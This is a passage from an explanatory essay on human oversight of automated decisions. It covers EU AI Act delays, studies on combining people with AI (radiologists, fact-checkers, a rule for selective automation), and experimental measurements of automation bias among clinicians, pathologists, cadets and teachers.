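None of these oversight duties applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation delaying them took effect on July 27, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, instead of August 2026, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as simplification that keeps the law's main provisions and risk-based approach. For now, a European bank that uses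 AI to score borrowers has to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR but not with Article 14 of the AI Act.

Some listed systems may never be subject to Article 14, because a developer can decide for itself that a system poses no significant risk. One possible ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system meant only to support a person can still determine the outcome if the person relies on it too much. The exemption does not cover listed systems that profile individuals, which the Act always treats as high-risk, so most credit-scoring and candidate-ranking software should remain within the rules.

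### When approval is a formality

Ben Green, the best-known critic of these laws, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. That claim depends on how often reviewers accept wrong advice. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because a promise of human oversight gives agencies and the public a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm. He said it also shifts responsibility from the officials who chose the algorithm to the front-line staff who must use it.

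Green concludes that governments should have to justify an algorithm before adopting it, not that they should automate fully. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight, and the public could then review the plan. If the agency could not make its case, it would not use the algorithm at all. Keeping the decision without a machine is therefore a third option, besides using a machine alone or a machine with a reviewer. That option is more realistic for a benefits office than for a shop that ranks products for millions of visitors.

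Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 14 assigns the duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the right ones. A developer can control the screen the reviewer sees and the instructions that come with it. But automation bias also depends on workload, fatigue, training and whether reviewers have to account for their decisions, and employers largely control these factors. They argue that employers should share the duty because Article 26 already requires them to provide competent and well-supported overseers. They also see a considerable risk that developers will do no more than tell reviewers that automation bias exists.

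The duty would be hard to enforce in any case. Careful people also make mistakes, so one wrong approval doesn't show that a reviewer was biased. An investigator would need a record of many decisions and would have to know what the right ones were. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose developer treats the results as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose ten men and ten women apply, and the software selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the developer's test, yet selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer who accepts the list may be deferring to the machine, or may have reasonably concluded that the numbers were too small to prove much.

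Laux and Ruschemeier also question why the Act names only automation bias. A developer worried about Article 14 might design warnings that make reviewers doubt correct results, and wrongly overturning a decision can violate someone's rights, just as wrongly approving one can. They suggest that the legislators may have preferred human errors to errors that shift power to machines. That choice of values is defensible, but it could lower accuracy.

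Bader objects that the software influences the decision before the reviewer sees anything. A recruiter may approve every interview, but by then the software has ranked the candidates, summarised the evidence and put one option first. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and the software shortlists ten. However carefully the recruiter studies those ten, she can't notice that the best applicant was among the other 490. The software alone rejected 98% of the applicants. In the Working Party's similar example, the employer needs an exception to sift applications this way, so the recruiter's approval of the shortlist wouldn't necessarily satisfy Article 22. Bader's article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how often good candidates are missed, but the problem follows from how a shortlist works.

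### Designing and testing oversight

Supporters of human approval can reply that these are faults in how organisations set up review, and that many are fixable. Bader proposes that companies record what their software ranked, filtered or set as the default, and who approved the result. Employees would get access to the alternatives, enough evidence to assess a recommendation, and a practical way to challenge it. The recruiter, for instance, could read a random sample of the rejected applications each week. Bader would also preserve apprenticeships so that junior staff still learn to make the judgements themselves.

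Laux and Ruschemeier would read Article 14 as requiring measures that actually reduce automation bias. They propose that the Act's technical standards, which were still being drafted when they wrote, refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on under-reliance. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the "gold standard", but they doubt that legislators would require such expensive testing for every high-risk system.

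A simple test can estimate how many errors a reviewer catches. Airport security agencies insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A bank could similarly mix 100 applications with known errors into a loan officer's normal work. If she caught 40, the bank could estimate that she catches 40% of such errors, give or take ten percentage points. The bank would also need to include correct decisions to see how many she wrongly changes. The test cannot cover errors that nobody has thought of, and catching those is one of the main reasons for having a reviewer.

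The resources given to human review matter as much as its design. For the lender in the earlier example, a half-hour review that caught a quarter of the errors would cost $20 and save $25 per application. Suppose a three-minute review costs $2, catches 5% of the errors and saves $5, and that neither review turns a correct decision into a wrong one. The lender gains only $2 more per application from the longer review, so it may not choose it. But if each error costs the applicant as much as it costs the lender, the total savings double, and the longer review leaves the two of them together $22 better off per application than the shorter one.

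## The case for splitting decisions between machine and person

Testing reviewers and giving them more time makes sense only if a person should be checking the machine's answer at all. Some economists doubt this, because their evidence suggests that people are bad at combining a machine's advice with their own judgement. They favour giving each case to either the machine or a person, as selective automation does.

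### How people and machines do together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis already mentioned, provides the broadest evidence. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On a test where scores typically vary by ten points around the average, that shortfall is about two points.

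Combining people with AI produced better results than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, notes that combining the two hurt performance on decisions but improved it on creating content. It also notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect, which left open whether newer systems had solved the problem.

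In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 results included a measure of the AI alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks. The researchers treat the benefit of dividing work as a hypothesis, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

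Some more optimistic results show that people do better with AI than without it, which is easier than doing better than the AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who worked with AI improved by 16 to 24 percentage points over working alone. An employer who could use the AI by itself needs to know whether a person adds anything to it. Still, people gained even on problems that the AI could not solve alone, so they were doing more than copying its answers.

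### Radiologists who saw the same X-ray as the AI

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Many people replied that radiologists would do best with AI assistance. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested that claim. In the August 2026 version, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. They saw each X-ray either alone or with the AI's probability that each condition was present, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays but had no access to the histories.

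Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared every answer with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history improved it by about 4%, so the radiologists could use information that the AI lacked. Their estimates also moved 18% closer to the AI's predictions when they saw them, so they were not ignoring the AI. The predictions made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, and these two effects cancelled out.

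The researchers traced the problem to two mistakes. They estimated how much weight radiologists gave each source of information, where probability theory requires a weight of 1. Radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 but the AI's only 0.26, so AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds of disease by 16 would only about double them. On average, radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias.

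Radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This error can explain why the advice sometimes made them worse. Underweighting cannot, because even a small adjustment in the right direction is an improvement. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, and a shadow on the X-ray leads a radiologist to put this patient's chance at 50%. The AI puts it at 30%. Because that is well above one in ten, she takes it as further evidence of disease and raises her estimate. But the AI's figure already takes the shadow into account, so a figure below hers is a reason to lower it.

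Most patients were best served by the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few by a radiologist with AI advice. The researchers expect that many more patients would benefit from the combination if radiologists learned to use the advice correctly, and 48% of radiologists already did better with it. *Against human-AI collaboration*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the result a cautionary note but doubted that it applies widely, because its author was "pretty sure" of doing better with Google's AI than either would alone. That may well be true of writing, since the 2024 meta-analysis found gains in creating content.

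### A rule for dividing the cases

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) worked out a general rule for which cases to automate. The figures below come from the paper's August 2026 version.

Suppose a machine classifies statements as true or false and gives each one a calibrated probability, *x*, of being true. If it decides alone, it picks the more likely answer, so its chance of being right is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. At *x* = 0.9 it answers "true" and is right 90% of the time. At *x* = 0.2 it answers "false" and is right 80% of the time.

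Now suppose that a person sees *x*, looks into the statement herself and makes the decision. Let *V*(*x*) be the share of such statements that she classifies correctly. The machine should decide alone whenever

max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*),

and the person should decide otherwise.

The advantage of this rule is that the designer doesn't need to know why people make mistakes. A person might trust herself too much, distrust the machine or stop making an effort, and *V*(*x*) would reflect any of these. The main assumption is that her accuracy depends only on the probability she sees, and not on how the designer words it or which other cases the machine decides.

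A reviewer who reasoned perfectly would never do worse than the machine, because she could adopt its answer whenever she had nothing better to go on. Economists call such a person a Bayesian, after Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. With a Bayesian reviewer, *V*(*x*) would never fall below max(*x*, 1 − *x*), so the only reason to let the machine decide alone would be the cost of her time. Any other argument for automating some of the cases depends on people using the machine's advice imperfectly.

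### Testing the rule on fact-checkers

To measure *V*(*x*), the researchers ran an online experiment in July 2024. Each of 1,501 Americans judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of them true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20. For every statement, they saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, which had no internet access.

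People who could see the AI's probability classified 73.5% of the statements correctly. The AI alone would have scored 73.3%, but the two did well on different statements. When the AI's probability was 0.5, it was right half the time and people were right 62% of the time, so sending 100 such statements to people produces 12 more correct answers. At 0.81, the AI was right 81% of the time and people 79%, so involving people loses two correct answers per hundred.

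The lines crossed at 0.33 and 0.69. The best policy was for the AI to decide alone outside that range and for people to decide within it, while still seeing the AI's probability. The researchers predicted that this selective automation would get 75.1% right, compared with 67.3% for people without AI help. These gains are modest, given that answering "true" every time would have scored 65.4%.

Two months later, about 2,000 new participants tried five arrangements, with eight statements under each.

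| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough signals from the AI | 73.2% | 72.5% |
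| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All the predictions were within 1.6 points of the results, which is good support for the rule in this setting. Selective automation beat both the AI alone and people who saw the AI's probability for every statement. It also cut the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds to 20.

The second row is the best evidence for giving each case to either the machine or a person. On the doubtful statements, showing people the AI's probability added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all the benefit came from deciding who should handle which statement. But if the machine may not decide anything alone, its advice is valuable, because people did 3.4 points better with it than without it.

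People fell short mainly because they were overconfident. Of the statements that first-stage participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and 16% of those they rated as certainly true were false. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, whereas getting people to weigh the AI's probability correctly would add only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, had given roughly the right weight to their own reading and far too little to the AI's. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

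The fact-checkers also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a probability of 1 than when it gave 0.5. Psychologists who study complacency would expect this. However, the participants still overruled the AI too often, even though they checked less carefully.

### The same calculation with a better machine

With this rule, researchers can estimate what would happen with a stronger AI without recruiting new participants, as long as people respond to a given probability the same way whichever machine produced it. The researchers did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, giving it web access and using a sample of 5,000 statements.

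| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Selective automation | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, people would still handle 139 of every 1,000 statements but would add only three or four correct answers, or about one for every 40 reviews. By the cost-of-review rule, reviews at fifty cents each would be worthwhile only if an error cost more than about $20. Most of the statements sent to people are close to the edge of the range, where people and the AI do almost equally well.

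Having people approve every decision looks much worse. People who saw Sol's probability and made every decision themselves would get 83.0% right, more than three points below Sol alone. This calculation is based on how amateurs behaved in 2024, so professional fact-checkers might do better. Even so, a reviewer who slightly improved GPT-4o's results would make Sol's worse unless she learned to overrule it less often.

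### Counting the same evidence twice

A better machine can be a less useful adviser if it mostly tells people what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the benefit of AI assistance as the value of the information the AI adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for using it badly.

A second opinion can be very valuable if it draws on new information. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If either one flags a patient, the chance of disease is only 6.5%. If both do, and their evidence is independent, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if the AI relies on exactly the same evidence as the doctor and always flags the same patients, its agreement adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treated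 that agreement as independent evidence would greatly overestimate the chance of disease.

Real cases lie between these extremes. In the model, the overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The model assumes that she treats the AI's estimate as independent of her own, an error called correlation neglect, and so counts the shared evidence twice.

Let *p* be the amount of information that everyone starts with, *h* the amount in the person's evidence and *m* the amount in the AI's. If the task is to estimate a number, the expected squared errors are:

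- person alone: 1 / (*p* + *h*)
- AI alone: 1 / (*p* + *m*)
- person with AI: 1 / (*p* + *h* + *m*) + 2λ*m* / (*p* + *h* + *m*)²

The first part of the last formula is the error she would make if none of the evidence overlapped. The second part is the error that overlap adds, which disappears when λ is zero.

For example, let *p* and *h* both equal 1. The AI has 1.2 times as much evidence as the person, and she already has two-thirds of it. The AI's advice lowers her expected error from 0.50 to 0.469, but the AI alone does better, at 0.455. A Bayesian who saw the same advice would do best, at 0.438, because she would count the shared evidence only once.

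The best arrangement depends on the overlap and on how good the AI has become. With *p* and *h* still equal to 1, the model gives three patterns. The figures in the table are the AI's information as a multiple of the person's.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (25%) | Never | Up to 2.56 | Above 2.56 |
| Intermediate (67%) | Below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.11 | Above 1.11 |
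| High (85%) | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps, because most of the information it provides is new to the person. When the overlap is intermediate, a weak AI does more harm than good, and an employer should withhold its advice until it improves. When the overlap is high, above 75% in this example, the advice is never worth having. The person should make the decisions until the AI has more information than she does, and the AI should make them after that.

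All three patterns end in full automation. As the AI improves, the evidence that only the person has becomes a smaller part of the total, while the error from double-counting shrinks more slowly. Eventually her involvement makes decisions worse. This would never happen with the Bayesian, who could still contribute whatever the AI didn't know, so the result depends on people not learning. Training could delay it, and so could a screen that separated the AI's new information from what the reviewer had already seen. The paper also proposes training AI to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap.

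Nobody has yet measured the overlap in a real workplace, so the thresholds only illustrate the model. The model also assumes that people know exactly how reliable the AI is, which neither the radiologists nor the fact-checkers seem to have known. But it suggests why the two experiments differed. The radiologists and their AI examined the same image, while the fact-checkers could search the web and GPT-4o could not. After controlling for the true answer, the fact-checkers' judgements were only weakly correlated with GPT-4o's.

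### When partial automation is cheaper

A machine good enough to work alone may cost more than it saves. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, March 2026) examines how much of a task a firm should automate. The machine and the person can share a single case, which makes this approach slightly different from selective automation. For instance, an AI might reduce a long list of possible diagnoses to a few and leave the radiologist to choose among them.

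The main argument for splitting decisions is that making an AI system more accurate gets increasingly expensive. By one estimate, a small system could replace about 80% of the human work in a simple yes-or-no judgement about an image. A larger one, with four times the data, five times the training steps and twenty times the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), could replace 91%. A firm should improve the system only while each improvement saves more in wages than it costs, and improvements will often stop being worthwhile before the machine can do the whole task.

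The researchers applied this to 420 visual tasks in 263 American occupations. If every firm had to build its own systems, automation would be worthwhile for only 10.8% of the pay for such work, 8.4% from partial automation and 2.4% from full automation. If the whole economy could share one system for each task, full automation would account for 95.8% and partial automation for less than 4%, because users would split the development cost.

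Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation often lasts rather than leading to full automation. Their figures support this mainly for firms that build their own systems. Sharing a system across the whole economy is an upper bound, but firms that rent the same general-purpose model are already part of the way there. The study covers only computer vision, and it assumes that a person can take over the machine's unfinished work without misjudging what the machine has done. If people handle shared cases as badly as the radiologists did, partial automation is less attractive than the figures make it appear.

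*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) uses a simpler model, which supports sharing a task in even fewer cases. It assumes that each party's cost, including risks, is proportional to how much of the task it does. The party with the lower cost should then do all of it. A mixture makes sense only if the costs are equal, if a rule requires some human involvement, or if tasks differ. Selective automation relies on differences between tasks, since two loan applications can look like the same task but differ greatly in difficulty.

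### What a split depends on

The machine's confidence has to be calibrated, or the rule will give it the wrong cases. Suppose it assigns a probability of 90% to a group of statements of which only 60% are true. The rule lets the machine decide them, and it gets 60% right, whereas fact-checkers shown a calibrated probability would have got about 65% right. A firm with enough past cases can correct this, as the researchers did, by replacing each stated probability with the share of statements given that probability that turned out to be true.

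How the firm obtains the probability also matters. GPT-4o scored 73.3% when the researchers calculated its confidence from the chances it gave to "true" and "false" as its next word, but 67.5% when they asked it for a probability. They had to use the cruder method of asking for Sol, because those chances are hard to obtain from newer reasoning models.

Calibration on last year's cases is useful only while this year's resemble them, and cases can change suddenly. The people judging them can change too. The estimate of *V*(*x*) came from participants who typically finished the whole experiment in 44 minutes, but a loan officer who sees only doubtful applications for two years might become unusually good at judging them or forget what an ordinary application looks like.

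The simple version of the rule treats all errors alike. If missing a disease is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a machine that estimates a 5% chance of disease should not clear the patient, even though it would be right 95% of the time. The method can weight errors differently, but somebody has to decide how much worse one error is than the other. Splitting decisions also does not avoid Article 22, which would still apply to the applications that a European lender's software decided alone.

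Most importantly, there has to be a right answer that people agree on and can observe. Even the fact-checking statements did not always have one. When the researchers examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer, they judged the official answer wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that sample is typical, Sol's real error rate is closer to 5% than to 14%. For the radiologists' answers, the only standard was the opinion of five specialists.

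A lender has a harder problem because it finds out whether the applicants it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether the ones it rejected would have. To check its software's confidence or its loan officers' accuracy on rejected applicants, it would have to lend to some of them anyway.

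## How often people accept wrong automated advice

Researchers can avoid the lender's problem by using cases whose answers they already know. Most figures on automation bias come from experiments of this kind, because accidents can't provide them. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts how operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system accepted its threat classifications during the 2003 Iraq War and fired on friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output and shot the plane down. Nobody counted how often crews handled the same kind of advice correctly, so neither accident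 shows how common such mistakes are.

### Measuring automation bias

A merchandiser's approval rate is a poor guide to how carefully she checks the software's proposals. Even if she approves a wrong proposal, she may not have deferred to the software, because she might have made the same mistake alone. In a 1992 flight-simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire, and 75% complied. But 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same error, so the automated checklist raised the error rate by 50 percentage points.

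The before-and-after method described earlier avoids this problem. Medical researchers call it a negative consultation when advice changes a right answer to a wrong one, and a positive consultation when it does the reverse. The method captures individual changes of mind, but it makes people form their own view first, whereas workplace software often shows its proposal from the start. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before they have formed a hypothesis.

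Other researchers give correct advice to one group and faulty advice to another. The measured effect of the faulty advice then depends on whether they compare the people who received it with the correctly advised group or with people who had no advice. For example, doctors might score 75% alone, 85% with correct advice and 73% with wrong advice. The two advised groups differ by 12 points, but ten of those come from correct advice raising scores and only two from wrong advice lowering them.

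A third method keeps the advice the same and changes only its label. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to judge cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after seeing a diagnostic signal. Some physicians saw the signal described as an AI prediction, and others as an equally accurate dipstick test result. This comparison separates the reaction to AI from excessive trust in advice generally, which would lead someone to follow a colleague's bad advice just as readily.

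When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer).

The weight a person gives to advice is how far they move from their own estimate towards it, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it. If a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the software's estimate is 40%, and she settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. Moving halfway is about right if the advice is independent of her own estimate and equally good, but people typically move only about 30% of the way towards other people's advice. A high weight is therefore not an error in itself, and giving more weight to a much better adviser would improve people's estimates.

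### The early evidence

In the flight-simulator experiment described earlier (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999), students with an automated aid missed more than a third of the events that the aid failed to announce, while students without one missed almost none. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), this disparity should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design.

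But the aid modestly improved performance on the 88 events where it worked. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it fails. If it raised accuracy by two percentage points when it worked and lowered it by 35 points when it missed an event, it would lower accuracy overall once it missed more than about 5% of events, and the aid in the experiment missed 6%.

In a 2012 systematic review of healthcare research, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found that decision-support software improved clinicians' overall performance in most studies, but warned that people often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce. They proposed counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician changes a correct decision to a wrong one after seeing the software's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) says the studies in the review reported rates of 6% to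 11%. It also cites a pooled analysis which found that wrong advice made an incorrect clinical decision 26% more likely. If clinicians would have been wrong 20% of the time without the advice, that increase would bring them to about 25%.

Some individual experiments found larger effects. Jovchevski and colleagues describe one from 2017 in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with no decision support.

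Experience only partly protects against automation bias. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms with the help of recommendations that were sometimes wrong. Wrong recommendations significantly reduced accuracy at every level of experience, though less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow them. But in the 1998 study of airline pilots, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. These results may be compatible. Experts can recognise a bad suggestion, but when a system fails to flag a problem, they have no suggestion to evaluate, and after years of reliable service they may have stopped checking for problems themselves.

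### Doctors with faulty advice from ChatGPT

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether training and a free choice about using AI would protect doctors from accepting its errors. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

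Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of both groups used it. Three physicians graded the participants' reasoning without knowing which group they were in. The grades covered the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, among other things. Physicians with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with faulty ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's top choice was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with faulty ones.

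Since only half the recommendations were faulty, each faulty one had a larger effect than the difference in averages. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, a faulty recommendation lowered the chance of a correct top diagnosis by about 29 percentage points. But few hospitals would use software that was wrong half the time. At an error rate of 5%, the same effect would lower accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with advice that was always right.

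The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show how the physicians would have done alone. Some of the gap may exist because correct advice helped one group, rather than because wrong advice misled the other. The result is still a serious warning about relying on training, because a 20-hour course did not enable these physicians to disregard the errors.

### Pathologists who changed their minds

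Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images with predictions from an AI, so the researchers could directly observe changes of mind. The AI was a working system, and the researchers did not invent its mistakes. It detected cells very accurately in about half the images and made substantial errors in the rest.

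Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it correctly showed whether a sample met that threshold. In only 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, experts changed their judgement of whether the sample met the threshold to agree with the AI. The AI corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and led the expert from a correct judgement to a wrong one in the other 38.

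The researchers report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%. This is a share of all 560 estimates, not of the correct judgements that were followed by wrong advice. In many of the 560, the error could not occur because the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. If there were 150 opportunities for the error, the rate would be about 25%. The 7% also includes some chance variation. An expert whose estimate is close to the 25% cutoff might land on the other side of it two weeks later without AI, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided.

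Even so, the experts' estimates became more accurate on average. Their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. But average accuracy can improve while decisions that depend on a threshold get worse. If the true figure is 40% and the AI moves an expert's estimate from 60% to 45%, her error shrinks by 15 points, but she would judge the sample suitable for sequencing either way. If the AI moves her from 27% to 23% when the true figure is 26%, her error grows by only two points, but she now rejects a suitable sample.

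There were 19 negative consultations both with and without the countdown, but the countdown increased their mean error from 19.4 to 27.8 points. Across all estimates, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44 in the final answer, compared with 0.55 for the expert's own first estimate. This nearly even split would be reasonable if the AI were as good as the expert, but the experts also moved towards the AI when its advice was poor, though less far.

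### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age in nine countries who had attended university. Participants had up to ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation attributed to either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

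The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's recommendation. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. As in the pathology experiment, these percentages understate how often people accepted wrong advice, because they include trials in which the AI was right. In a statistical model of only the trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

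Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the machine's. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, but the groups also differed in nationality and in many other ways besides training, and the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

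Another result makes automation itself look less important. Across right and wrong advice combined, the public changed their answers in 12.1% of trials with the AI and 11.1% with the human analyst, while the cadets changed theirs in 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The cadets responded more to what the researchers told them about the adviser's testing and training, switching in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described these as extensive and in 4.6% when they described them as still under way.

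The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure probably exaggerates algorithm aversion. The cadets took part in 1,180 easier trials. If 44% of those involved AI advice, as in the experiment overall, the cadets received advice in about 519. The analysis covers 516 trials, so it seems to include nearly all of those with advice, even those where the AI confirmed the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right and kept her answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected its advice.

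### Experts doing their own work

Ziadeh and Knoche's survey raises a more general doubt about the evidence. Among the experiments they reviewed on AI that explains its recommendations, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, who earn more by finishing quickly, and asked them to make judgements in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. In two others, people with relevant expertise did something unlike their normal work. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did a realistic version of their own job, as they did in all four experiments that found none.

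This is a good reason not to apply a rate from online workers to professionals. It is weaker evidence that professionals are safe from the bias, because a count of studies doesn't account for how large each study was or how strongly it tested for the bias. The physicians in Pakistan and Dratsch's radiologists did tasks close to their own work, and wrong advice still lowered their accuracy considerably. But Agarwal and colleagues found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and the fact-checkers in the previous section also followed the AI too rarely.

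*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment in which the errors were easy to see. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a student's exercise that had received 5 out of 10, along with a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which should have received 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, which should have received 2. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the rest that an AI had. The table shows how far the teachers' own marks were from the correct one.

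| Mark on the exercise | Correct mark | Average error when a colleague gave the 5 | Average error when an AI gave the 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After adjustment, the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22%, when the mark was too harsh. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. Teachers who believed an AI had given the harsh mark tended to see the grader as more competent, and statistically this perception accounted for about 73% of the effect. The researchers treat this as suggestive because they asked about competence only after the teachers had graded the exercise. The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, although some of these differences were uncertain.

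The experiment therefore found evidence of automation bias, but only for one direction of error. Much of the problem had nothing to do with automation. Even when the answers were already marked and the score supposedly came from a colleague, teachers ended up 1.4 points from the correct mark, and the AI label added much less than that. A mark already on the page influences the next person to grade the work, whether a human or a machine put it there, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

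### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Each of these experiments counts accepting wrong advice as an error, since the resulting answer is wrong. But people who follow the advice of a judge more accurate than themselves will sometimes get an answer wrong because they followed it.

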